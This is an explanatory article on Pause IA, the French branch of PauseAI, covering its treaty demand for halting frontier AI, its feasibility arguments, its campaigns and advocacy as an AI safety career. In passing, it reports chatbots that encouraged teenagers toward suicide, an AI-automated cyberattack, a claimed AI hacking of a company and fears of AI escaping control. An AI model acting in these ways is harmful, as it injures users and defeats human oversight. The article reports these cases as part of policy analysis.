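# Pause IA and French-language public advocacy as a career in AI safety

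## What is Pause IA, and what does it ask for?

Pause IA is a French nonprofit association that campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. It is the French member of PauseAI, a federation of national groups that began in the Netherlands in 2023. On its makesense jobs page, *Pause IA*, the association says it aims to alert French citizens and public authorities to the dangers of the AI race and push them to oppose it. It belongs to the activist end of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems through technical research, policy work or public campaigning.

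Pause IA's argument depends on four terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has announced such a system, but the leading companies are trying to build one. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that more than a thousand experts and public figures, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public accepts it. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Pause IA thinks superintelligence poses one because nobody yet knows how to control a system more capable than its makers. The association uses "pause" to mean a halt, under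 a binding international treaty, to developing more capable general-purpose AI. Work on narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, could continue.

### History

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The name came from an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Otherwise it was mostly a Discord chat server with weekly calls. Individual volunteers from the server started groups in their own countries.

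Maxime Fournes, a machine-learning engineer, did the most to build the French group. He joined in November 2023 after a sabbatical and worked on it full-time and unpaid for two years. The group was using its present name by early 2025. Pause IA's *Presentation Document*, a prospectus for a conference on the eve of that February's AI summit in Paris, introduces the organiser as the "French branch of Pause AI". The group is legally an association, the usual French form for a nonprofit, and has its own board (*bureau*).

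In December 2025 Fournes left to run PauseAI Global, the federation's central team. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* names Clémence Peyrot as the new director in France. Peyrot had been a campaign manager at PAZ, an animal advocacy organisation. Meindertsma now sits on the board that Fournes reports to.

The best figures for the French group's size come from a mid-2026 fundraising appeal, da Rui and Fournes (2026), *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. Pause IA then had more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll, and it had launched ten new local groups since December. These are the organisation's own figures, published to attract donors, and even by these figures it was small. The whole federation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than fifteen countries. Da Rui and Fournes call the French group their first self-sustaining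 chapter, which mattered because the central team had money only until October 2026.

### How the federation works

PauseAI consists of one international entity (the Dutch foundation Stichting PauseAI) and national groups. PauseAI leaves national strategy to those groups, which typically have their own legal entity, website and social media accounts.

Under a shared charter, every chapter adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters may add to these documents but may not contradict them. The central team coordinates international campaigns and leaves almost all other decisions to the chapters. It owns the brand, which chapters use under a licence it can revoke. It also intends to take over the domains and social media channels that chapters depend on, so that it could withdraw those too, though da Rui and Fournes wrote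 in mid-2026 that this was unfinished.

The French director reports to the federation's organising director and coordinates closely with the French board, according to PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*, the notice for the post that Fournes was leaving. PauseAI also told applicants to refine the association's existing strategy rather than invent a new one. Pause IA therefore has real autonomy in how it campaigns but much less in what it campaigns for. If the French board came to prefer, say, national licensing of AI models over a treaty, it would have to persuade the federation or give up the name.

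PauseAI US is outside this arrangement. It is a separate American nonprofit led by Holly Elmore, with its own approach, and da Rui and Fournes open their appeal by saying that it does not concern that organisation. The separation is easy to miss, since PauseAI has listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, alongside Peyrot. Several people who replied to the appeal asked why two bodies with nearly the same name exist, and one pointed out that both will be praised or blamed for what either does, even though they are legally separate.

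### The demand

PauseAI (2024) set out the most detailed version of the demand in a proposal dated October 2024. All United Nations member states would sign a treaty creating an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size and again before releasing it. Training a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would be legal only if the system's safety could be guaranteed.

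The proposal defines "more powerful than GPT-4" by three alternative tests, any of which is enough:

- the model has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- its training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

To catch violations, the agency would track chips, inspect data centres and chip factories, monitor electricity use, follow the money and reward whistleblowers.

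The proposal's GPT-4 threshold is out of date. Companies have sold far stronger models for years, so a treaty that applied it literally in late 2026 would ban training systems weaker than those already in daily use. Da Rui and Fournes describe the goal more loosely, as a global moratorium on training "the most capable systems", with verification and a standing body to enforce it. They call the pause a means of preventing catastrophe and would back a better one if it appeared, but they think a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies.

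### Could a pause work?

Pause IA makes its case to French readers in *La faisabilité d'une pause* ("the feasibility of a pause"). The article is undated, but two remarks place it in 2024 or very early 2025. Pause IA mentions a "recent" report for the American government that recommends moratoria on AI development, probably the one that the consultancy Gladstone AI published in March 2024. It also describes the United Nations declaration on human cloning, which dates from March 2005, as nearly twenty years old.

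Pause IA's technical argument starts with the specialised chips needed in huge numbers to train a frontier model. It proposes to monitor these chips as governments monitor the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and argues that this is practicable because so few firms can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia is the only designer of the best ones.

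The claim about ASML is the strongest part of this argument. The company has already blocked some exports on national-security grounds and has built remote shutdown into its machines, as PauseAI points out. The claim about Nvidia is weaker, since Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory rather than from the designer. Chips also get past export controls. Euronews' *Chine–États-Unis* (2026) describes a quarrel between Beijing and Washington in November 2026 after a buyer obtained banned Nvidia H800 chips. This counts only partly against the argument, because export controls have to work against the country that wants the chips, whereas under a treaty that country would have agreed to the inspections. But it does suggest how easily chips could escape inspection if a major power stayed out.

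A more serious difficulty is that control through chips will only work for a time. Training gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve, and PauseAI concedes that a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware. In response, it would consider restricting the publication of more efficient algorithms and limiting progress in chips. These measures are far more intrusive than monitoring a handful of factories, and Pause IA leaves them out of its French article.

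Pause IA cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, along with the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, the Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, 197 parties agreed to stop producing CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1986. These treaties show that states can agree to forgo a technology, but they are weaker evidence that states would forgo more advanced AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while an AI company that stops at its present models has no equivalent product to sell. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret bioweapons programme after joining it.

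Pause IA finds human cloning especially instructive. The United Nations declaration on cloning was not binding, yet some sixty countries later banned the practice wholly or in part, and nobody has confirmed a case. The association infers that a series of national laws might be enough to stop a dangerous technology. But hardly anyone with money or power wanted to clone people, which weakens the comparison with AI. Da Rui and Fournes come close to granting this when they write that the cloning moratorium needed no strong political constituency, but that an AI pause needs one because the incentives to continue are so strong.

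Their appeal also weakens another argument in the article. Pause IA had argued that AI would be easier to regulate than petrochemicals, because the dangerous kind was not yet part of everyday life and only a few laboratories were building it. By 2026, da Rui and Fournes were warning that governments were putting AI into critical infrastructure, including defence, and that the industry's lobby already had significant influence over policymakers. On public opinion, Pause IA reports that nearly 70 percent support a pause and more than 60 percent support a treaty banning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas. The first figure is close to the 64 to 69 percent that PauseAI gives for the American public, so it is probably also American and a poor guide to French opinion.

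### One country or all of them?

The article is weakest on who would have to take part. Pause IA recognises that if one country regulates alone, continued development in neighbouring countries becomes a threat to its security, and it must either stop them or give up. But Pause IA then sets this problem aside, arguing that a global agreement is not yet strictly necessary because a pause in the United States, or even in California alone, could be enough. It says China and the rest of the world "seem considerably behind" and could join a treaty later.

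That premise has not held up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. China is also ambitious. Da Rui and Fournes mention a reported $295 billion plan in Beijing for a network of data centres. Chinese progress might slow without American work to learn from. But if the lag is still similar to what it was with R1, a Chinese laboratory would reach the point at which the Americans had paused within months, and Pause IA's argument depends on a delay of years.

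In October 2024 the PauseAI federation still held that individual countries, above all the United States, "can and should" pause immediately, though it added that no country would keep up a pause for long unless the others followed. Da Rui and Fournes now define the demand as a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause". Their reason is as much about politics as about the state of Chinese AI. They argue that a movement that seems to want only the West to stop reinforces the belief that China would win.

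Pause IA's recent campaigning follows the newer line and no longer matches the old article's case for California alone. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that the march Pause IA had called for 14 November 2026 would run from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. The organisers' appeal, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* (L'Agenda Militant Indépendant), asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to agree to end the AI race.

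A treaty that needs both presidents is harder to get. In September, the US and Chinese governments were seeking a dialogue on their shared concerns, according to Euronews' *Les États-Unis et la Chine veulent instaurer un "dialogue IA"* (2026). Two months later, five days after the march, Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected worldwide regulation of AI, while Xi favoured cooperation on safety. There is some movement below the level of presidents. In June, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued for a worldwide system that would let companies agree to slow down or stop without fear of a rival pulling ahead, as franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported. Rochefort's *Pause obligatoire, prison, destruction des modèles* (2026) covers a bill proposed by two Democrats in Washington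 to ban superintelligence, but this would be a national law, not the treaty Pause IA wants.

A French association may have little influence over a bargain between Washington and Beijing. One reader of da Rui and Fournes guessed that a treaty is about three times as likely to go through if the push comes from American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted to having no evidence for the number. France has more diplomatic weight than Australia, but a French push would still be somewhat less effective than an American one. The federation responds that somebody has to convene the talks, as Britain did for the first AI safety summit in 2023, and that a third country can propose terms that neither rival would accept from the other. An Australian campaigner in the same discussion as that reader initially gave a pause treaty a 15 percent chance and had since raised the estimate, though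 to "nowhere near 50%". Pause IA argues that the stakes are high enough to justify trying even if the chance of success is small.

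## What do its campaigners do, and what have they achieved?

Pause IA publishes articles, puts speakers in the media, organises emails and demonstrations, and asks politicians for commitments. Campaigners can easily count outputs such as press articles, emails and marchers, but it is much harder to establish whether the work has led to outcomes such as a shift in public opinion, a vote or a law. Nearly all the published figures on Pause IA are for outputs, and most come from the organisation itself.

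### The newsletter

Pause IA has a free newsletter on Substack, a platform that emails posts to subscribers. By December 2025 it had published twelve issues, the latest seven months earlier, though Reletter, a directory of newsletters, listed it as weekly. Reletter shows no subscriber count, but it shows what seem to be likes for the two latest posts, four for one and three for the other, so the active readership was probably tiny.

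Both posts bring English-language material to French readers. One presents a French version of a 2015 series on the AI revolution by the American blogger Tim Urban. The other adapts an article from PauseAI's international blog about why AI models are unpredictable.

Pause IA ends its newsletter article on the feasibility of a pause by inviting readers to join, especially if they accept that the major risks exist and have no better strategy to offer. The article doesn't include a letter to send or an event to attend.

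In the same article, Pause IA briefly defends protest. It admits that some demonstrations achieve nothing, but says that others have won what they asked for and that AI activism could do the same. It doesn't name a successful protest or say how often protests succeed, so its argument is a reason not to rule protest out, but not evidence that it works. It gives a more specific reason for demonstrating outside AI laboratories, which is that a firm's reputation matters to its customers, employees and recruiters.

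### Press, television and podcasts

Pause IA reaches far more people through the press, television and podcasts than through its own newsletter. In December 2025 PauseAI counted about thirty articles in French publications on the French group's protests. It also said that Fournes had appeared in television discussions and on many podcasts, with many episodes passing 100,000 views. These are PauseAI's own figures, from its announcement of Fournes's promotion, and it did not list the articles or episodes. If the articles were spread over the two years Fournes gave to the group, they average a little more than one a month.

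Views are a weak measure of influence because they don't show how many people watched to the end or changed their minds. But podcasts do reach people who would never look for a campaign group. In *AI*, an episode of the IT consultancy delaware's podcast, the hosts say they usually discuss AI's "infinite potential", but this time they talk to Fournes about cybersecurity, the manipulation of information and AI that escapes control. He thinks these risks could be as devastating as the atomic bomb.

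*Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle*, the March 2026 issue of the Belgian research group Gresea's journal, has a long interview that shows how Fournes puts the case to a lay audience. Much of the issue is sharply critical of the big technology companies, so its readers probably needed little persuading to distrust the AI industry. Fournes spent more effort separating his argument from hostility to technology in general.

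When Gresea asked whether the group was neo-Luddite, he replied that it was in favour of technology and judged AI systems case by case. He stressed that a pause would leave existing systems in use. He also said the group strictly forbids violence, including damage to property, and immediately bans anyone who jokes about destroying a data centre. His reasons are partly practical, since he said nobody linked to sabotage gets a hearing at the Senate, a meeting with members of the European Parliament or an invitation from serious media.

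Gresea then raised the common suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Fournes answered that independent researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom developed the argument, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped talking about it because it brought them bad press. The second point was soon out of date, because by June 2026 Anthropic was publicly arguing for a system that would let companies slow down together.

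Fournes sorts the dangers into three groups:

- misuse, such as an almost fully automated cyberattack on about thirty companies that Anthropic had disclosed;
- damage to society as a whole, such as job losses too fast for people to adapt to;
- accidents, in which a system does something its developers never intended, because even they don't know what it has learned.

As an example of an accident, Fournes cites teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots that ended up encouraging them to do so. Readers can see this problem without believing in superintelligence. But a chatbot that harms its users is very different from a system that kills nearly everyone, and Fournes connects the two mostly by saying that AI gets harder to control as it gets more powerful.

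He says that AI safety researchers put the probability of human extinction from AI at about 30 percent on average. This isn't a neutral estimate, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become safety researchers. He also calls the field's conclusions unanimous, although the International AI Safety Report, which he recommends as a summary, records wide disagreement about loss of control. His fallback argument, that even a tenth of the figure, 3 percent, would justify an unprecedented mobilisation, is better because a reader can accept it without trusting the 30 percent.

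In the same issue, Gresea asked Hugues Bersini, a computer scientist at the Université libre de Bruxelles, what he thought of Fournes's demand. Bersini said that he shared the alarm of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom he knows, and that loss of control was the real risk. He didn't say whether he supported a pause. Fournes's campaigning had prompted the question, but Bersini attributed his own concern to Hinton and Bengio.

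### The jobs campaign

The best-documented French campaign is the one on jobs, which was still running in mid-2026. It was the French part of a campaign that PauseAI ran across several countries under the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job". The federation was open about wanting to start with something many people already worry about and lead them from there to catastrophic risk. Jobs are also a concern in their own right, since Fournes includes sudden mass unemployment among the dangers of AI.

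In its mid-2026 fundraising appeal, PauseAI listed what the French group had produced:

- a public survey that *Le Monde* relayed;
- an op-ed in the weekly *Le Nouvel Obs*;
- an estimated 1,000 or more emails to selected decision-makers;
- three simultaneous demonstrations in French cities;
- six partner organisations;
- more than seventy testimonies, which the group reused as campaign material.

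This is a lot of activity for a group with a little over a hundred paying members, and the partners and the press gave it an audience beyond its supporters. We can't tell from the list how much of that audience took any notice. PauseAI didn't say how many people answered the survey, or whether it was a representative poll or an open questionnaire. If it was a questionnaire that campaigners passed around, the answers would mostly show what people who were already worried think. An op-ed means that an editor found the argument worth printing, which is useful, but it doesn't mean that the magazine endorses the argument.

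Supporters sent the emails with Activoice, a tool that PauseAI introduced in 2026. Each national group draws up its own list of politicians, and a supporter can send one of them a personalised message in under a minute. The first campaign to use Activoice was also the first for which PauseAI could track how many people took part.

The significance of 1,000 emails depends on how many people received them. If they were spread evenly over the 925 members of the French parliament, each would have received about one, which an office could easily overlook. A deputy's staff would probably notice more than thirty, the number each recipient would have received if only thirty people were contacted. PauseAI described the recipients as targeted, which suggests a number closer to thirty, but it didn't say how many there were or how many politicians replied. In mid-2026 it was still setting up a database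 to record contacts and responses.

French people were worried about AI and jobs before the campaign began. *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l'emploi ?* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026), a French Treasury paper, cites a 2025 survey in which 62 percent saw AI as a risk to employment. Jobs are therefore a sensible place to start, but a poll showing a worried majority in late 2026 would not be evidence of the campaign's effect unless that majority had grown. Even then, ordinary news about layoffs might explain the growth.

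French politicians were interested in the subject too. On 8 April 2026 a committee of the Assemblée nationale questioned economists about how many jobs AI might replace and what that would mean for a welfare system funded largely through work. If parliament legislates on AI and employment, it will have had plenty of reasons unrelated to Pause IA.

A better test of the campaign would be whether people who came because they were worried about jobs went on to support a treaty. The only evidence comes from Britain, where PauseAI and groups that campaign on present-day harms organised a march in London in February 2026. PauseAI says that participants who came because of those harms agreed on a pause by the end. This is encouraging for the strategy, but it is an organiser's account, and the participants had just marched alongside placards calling for a pause.

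### Elections, the G7 and conferences

Before the municipal elections of March 2026, Pause IA asked candidates to sign pledges on AI safety. PauseAI reports that this attracted national press coverage, but doesn't say how many candidates signed or how many signatories won. Town halls choose which AI tools their services use and have a say over building permits for data centres, but they have no power over the training of the largest models. The campaign's value was probably in the press coverage and the contacts it made, since some local politicians later enter parliament.

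Each pledge has a name attached, so anyone with the list could check what the winning signatories did afterwards. If Pause IA published the names and followed them up, it would have better evidence of political influence than it gets from counting emails.

Pause IA also ran a campaign around the 2026 G7 summit, which France hosted. PauseAI reports that the French group turned the campaign into a ready-made kit that other national groups can reuse, which could save their volunteers a good deal of work. PauseAI doesn't report any effect on the summit.

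Conferences are a slower way of gaining attention. Pause IA planned a full day of talks for the eve of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, under the working title "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI". It wanted to bring experts, organisations and citizens together to discuss practical ways of steering AI, because it thought many people felt powerless. When it wrote the prospectus, it had not confirmed the auditorium or chosen between 8 and 9 February.

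PauseAI later credited the French group with the largest French-speaking AI safety conference so far. This is probably the same event, though PauseAI doesn't give its date or attendance. There have been few other French-speaking AI safety conferences to compare it with. The campaigners also speak at events organised by others. In December 2025 PauseAI advertised talks and a Q&A with Fournes and Jérémy Perret at a large three-day AI conference in Paris. The audience there would have included people who work with AI and had not come to hear about its dangers.

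### The march of 14 November 2026

The Paris march was a more ambitious attempt to attract attention. The organisers chose the date because Donald Trump was due to travel to China four days later to meet Xi Jinping. According to the two-hour programme published in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, marchers would gather near the American embassy at eleven, follow the Seine, stop near the Chinese embassy at noon and finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Organisers planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day.

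The route made a good news story. Boero, writing for the technology site Clubic, announced the march eight days ahead and put the route's symbolism in the headline. But the march had to compete for reporters with other protests that day. Linternaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026) reported that several groups with different demands had called demonstrations in Paris and the regions, and that the authorities expected to deploy 70,000 police and gendarmes across the country.

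There seems to be no published attendance count. PauseAI said 300 people joined the London march of February 2026 and called it the largest AI safety protest up to then. A few hundred people in Paris would therefore have been a good turnout for this movement, though small for a French demonstration.

Pause IA's partner in Paris was Stop the AI Race. According to Sloan, a writer who joined one of the group's marches in San Francisco, its central demand is that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development if all the other major laboratories credibly do the same. A company could make this commitment immediately, without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. Sloan admired the demand for being clear and achievable, and would not have joined a march with a vague message that AI is bad. This is one person's reaction, but it supports the campaigners'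 view that a movement needs a precise request.

The march had no visible effect on its two main targets. Five days later Trump rejected worldwide regulation of AI. A demonstration in Paris was unlikely to change American policy within a week, and French press coverage and new supporters were more realistic goals. The organisers asked people to register online, which would have given them a contact list for later.

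### Effects on opinion and policy

PauseAI advertised for a new French director who would make the group "a significant voice in the French AI governance landscape" and build a strong network of local groups. The network has made real progress, with ten new local groups in about six months. There is less evidence that PauseAI has influenced governance. In its mid-2026 appeal, PauseAI mentioned no French law, vote or official statement that its campaigning had brought about, and offered no polling from before and after a French campaign. It had every reason to include such results, because it wrote the appeal to persuade donors.

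PauseAI has stronger claims to influence elsewhere. After its conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, it reported that Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through parliament, had suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI to restrict development beyond certain capability thresholds under some conditions. This is only a suggestion, but it is close to what PauseAI wants and comes from someone with influence over the rules.

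In 2025, PauseAI's British group organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which sixty policymakers signed. *Time*'s article on the letter established that the company had not given the British government's AI institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have intended to do so anyway, but the letter had a specific target, and the company soon moved in the direction the campaigners wanted. Pause IA has not yet reported anything comparable in France.

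If French opinion or policy changes, Pause IA will have trouble showing that it was responsible, because other groups are now making similar demands. In August 2026 the campaign organisation WeMove Europe launched a French-language petition asking the EU to lead efforts to suspend the development of dangerous AI until independent evaluators find it safe. WeMove Europe's *L'IA doit être à notre service* (2026) opens with the claim that Meta's AI hacked a real company. Such incidents may well change more minds than any campaign.

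In December a separate collective, IA Réveillons-nous ("AI, let's wake up"), held a press conference in Paris to call for a citizens' convention on AI. La Brèche (2026) reports that the collective's founder, the musician Laura Operti, was shaken to discover that the pieces she had been hired to play were AI-generated, and refused to play them. The collective has petitioned the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an official advisory body. If the council agrees, campaigners for a pause will have a new place to make their case, but most of the credit will belong to Operti's collective.

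Pause IA could get better evidence without commissioning expensive polls. French deputies can put written questions to ministers, and parliament publishes the questions and answers. If deputies who received the Activoice emails began asking about superintelligence or an AI treaty, while similar deputies who received none did not, the association could reasonably claim some of the credit.

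## Why would someone choose this work over research or policy?

Maxime Fournes could have gone into technical research. By 2023 he had spent about ten years in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI models. Alarmed by the progress that followed GPT-3.5, he took a sabbatical and spent about six months working out where he could have the most impact. He chose PauseAI, where he worked full-time without pay for two years. He and Matilda da Rui explain the choice in their fundraising appeal, arguing that AI safety lacks organised voters more than it lacks good arguments, and that almost nobody is organising voters.

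### The missing voters

Da Rui and Fournes begin with an imagined meeting in which an expert from ControlAI, a group that lobbies politicians about the risk of extinction, briefs a member of the European Parliament. The member more or less believes the expert but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and her voters never mention the subject. In a second version, she gets the same briefing after six months of hearing from worried constituents, and she expects them to remember the issue at the next election. That makes it politically possible for her to act.

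Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, compares politicians who keep quiet about AI to fund managers. When a manager loses money on the same investments as everyone else, clients blame the market, but when the loss comes from an unusual bet, they blame the manager and leave. He thinks politicians keep quiet to avoid the same kind of blame, and that a visible movement would make it safer for them to speak.

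On this theory of change, a pause needs five things:

- public support visible enough that leaders gain by signing a treaty;
- agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is the responsible course;
- enough political will in several major powers that staying out looks unattractive;
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
- an organisation that can turn a sudden event, such as an AI disaster, into political action before attention fades.

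Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI can help build public support, political will and readiness for a sudden event. They mostly leave agreement among elites and the framework to experts and policy organisations.

This division of labour comes from Bill Moyer, an American strategist who argued that social movements stall unless people fill four roles. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Reformers work inside institutions, briefing politicians and drafting laws, as ControlAI does. Change agents organise citizens and win over the majority. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance.

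Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI a change agent because it uses protests to show politicians how many people care, though most people would probably call a group that holds protests a rebel. They admit that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb. But if it is even roughly right, whether research, policy or advocacy is the best career depends on which has the greatest shortage of people.

### Does the argument hold?

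The evidence that politicians are waiting for voters is thin. The imagined meeting is based on the case of Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. The appeal's summary has a stronger version, in which an unnamed member "could not act without public support". Even a politician who said that might have been politely turning the campaigners down.

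A PauseAI volunteer in Australia has a similar story. At the volunteer's first meeting with a politician's office, a staffer said that no constituent had ever raised AI. This fits the theory, but the staffer also said that AI policy wasn't their boss's department, and more letters wouldn't change that.

There is also evidence against this theory. By about May 2025, PauseAI's British group had never drawn fifty people to a protest, yet that August it published its letter to Google DeepMind, signed by sixty politicians. This suggests that politicians will take small steps before there is a movement behind them. It doesn't refute the theory, because signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than voting for a treaty.

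The best criticism came from a commenter at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French nonprofit that works on AI safety policy. The commenter agreed that political will is the bottleneck but pointed out that the American government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public pressure. They also thought surveys, such as one CeSIA ran in France, can already show legislators and candidates what voters want, though they matter less to civil servants. If so, a policy organisation can supply some of the public mandate without building a movement.

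Fournes argues that a lasting international pause would hurt both a powerful industry and governments that want to lead in AI, so even sympathetic politicians won't pursue it without public pressure. He conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency, and added that a president can reverse a predecessor's decision as quickly as it was made.

Recent history partly supports him. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with two tangible results, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute survived a change of government. Insider work can therefore last, though an executive order is easy to lose because it depends on one president.

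The theory is least convincing on the major powers. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is independent, so the federation has no direct way to press the US or Chinese government. One potential donor who thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available gave this as the main reason for not having donated. French voters can influence those governments only through the French government.

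Some funders think countries like France matter. In autumn 2026 Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on what such countries could do, for instance as suppliers to the chip industry or as neutral parties that check whether others are keeping an agreement. But Astralis addressed its call to "researchers, writers, builders and conveners", which makes it a better argument for policy work in Paris than for organising marches there.

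### Three careers compared

The paths differ most in how people get in and how they find out whether they are any good.

| | Technical research | Policy work | Public advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily tasks | Experiments on models, code, papers | Briefings, draft proposals, surveys, meetings with officials | Training volunteers, running events, talking to the press, writing to politicians |
| Skills | Machine learning, programming, statistics | Knowledge of law and institutions, concise writing, discretion | Public speaking, organising, patience |
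| Usual way in | A master's degree or doctorate, or a research fellowship | A master's degree, an internship, or a job in government | Volunteering |
| Pay | A salary, often high in industry | A salary, usually lower than in industry | Usually none; a few salaried posts |
| Feedback | Often within weeks | Months or years | Immediate on turnout, very slow on policy |
| Exit options | AI companies, universities, government testing | Ministries, think tanks, consultancies | Other campaigns, communications, politics |

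Advocacy is by far the easiest of the three to enter. A doctorate in France usually takes at least three years, whereas a volunteer can start this week. One software developer went to PauseAI's training conference in Brussels in February 2026 and by March had quit his job to volunteer full-time. He wrote that he was "a normal guy" who could not have worked in AI safety otherwise.

Advocacy can be difficult even though it is easy to start. The Australian volunteer spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician and left the first meeting confused and demoralised. New volunteers there now get sample emails and can take an experienced colleague to meetings. The Australian volunteer works in IT automation and finds the measures of success vaguer in advocacy than in the day job. The volunteer also feels temperamentally unsuited to advocacy, but continues because so few people do it.

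Much of a full-time organiser's work is helping others campaign. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new local group's first event with people in the town, travels there, helps them hand out flyers, and keeps the group going if its leader leaves. Paid organisers at PauseAI US do more political work. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, lobbies Congress, puts voters in touch with their representatives and holds workshops on writing letters and emails. Someone who wants to spend most of the week thinking about AI would probably enjoy research more.

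Campaigners can say things that policy staff can't easily say. The CeSIA commenter thought an organisation like CeSIA would have struggled to criticise prominent AI sceptics as publicly as Pause IA did. Policy staff have to stay on good terms with officials who may disagree with them, and usually have to ask for something more palatable than a "pause". Someone who would find that restraint dishonest will be happier in advocacy. But public campaigning may make it harder to move into a ministry or an AI company later, though a researcher who takes up campaigning can still fall back on their technical qualification.

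### Pay and job security

Most people in PauseAI are unpaid. For 2026, PauseAI aimed to raise €21,000 for volunteer stipends of €175 a month, enough for ten people for the year. Each stipend is about a tenth of the full-time French minimum wage. It may let someone cut their hours elsewhere, but it can't cover rent. Even a doctoral student in France gets at least €2,300 a month before deductions.

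There are some salaried posts. In 2025 a grant from the Future of Life Institute allowed PauseAI to advertise four, and Pause IA has staff of its own. Da Rui and Fournes say what they would do with more money:

- $300,000 a year would keep the executive team and two training conferences going.
- About $1 million would pay for an operations director, two regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser.
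- About $3.5 million would pay for five regional organisers, senior public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, and the federation's first paid advertising.

The jobs in the two larger budgets depended on donors Pause IA had not yet found. According to the appeal, the money would run out in October 2026, but Fournes later reported a donation that should fund the central team for two more months, until about December. If the money did run out, he planned to return to a volunteer-run structure.

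PauseAI does not appear to have announced since then whether it has secured the money for 2027. Its French group still held the Paris march in November, and Fournes asked for more volunteers in a later, undated post. Neither is much evidence about salaries, since volunteers could do both.

The British group was in more immediate financial trouble. It costs about £100,000 a year, and the central team, which had paid for everything, could fund it only until the end of June 2026. An early appeal to supporters raised about £5,000, enough for less than three weeks. This group had organised the federation's largest march and the DeepMind letter, so a good record by the movement's standards does not guarantee a salary.

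Pause IA is safer because it doesn't depend on the central team's money, but membership fees alone probably don't cover its payroll. One full-time employee on the French minimum wage costs more than €20,000 a year, so a hundred members would each have to pay over €200 to fund that one job. An applicant for a job there should ask who else funds it and how many months of salaries it has in the bank.

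Researchers have much larger funders than PauseAI does. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. By mid-2026 the PauseAI federation had spent under $600,000 in total, less than a sixtieth of that. Forethought, a research institute, asked in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) for $3.9 million to expand its work up to June 2027, more than PauseAI's most ambitious annual budget.

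Chen (2026) observes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of the money for research comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. Chen asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. Many researchers could lose their grants in such a crash, while Pause IA's members would presumably keep paying their subscriptions.

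### Neglected, or just weak?

Fournes says the most convincing reason for his choice is the federation's tiny budget. The reasoning is that the first people and money in a field usually go to the most useful jobs, so one more organiser at Pause IA should achieve more than one more researcher in a crowded field. But the budget may also be small because informed funders looked at the work and thought it wouldn't succeed.

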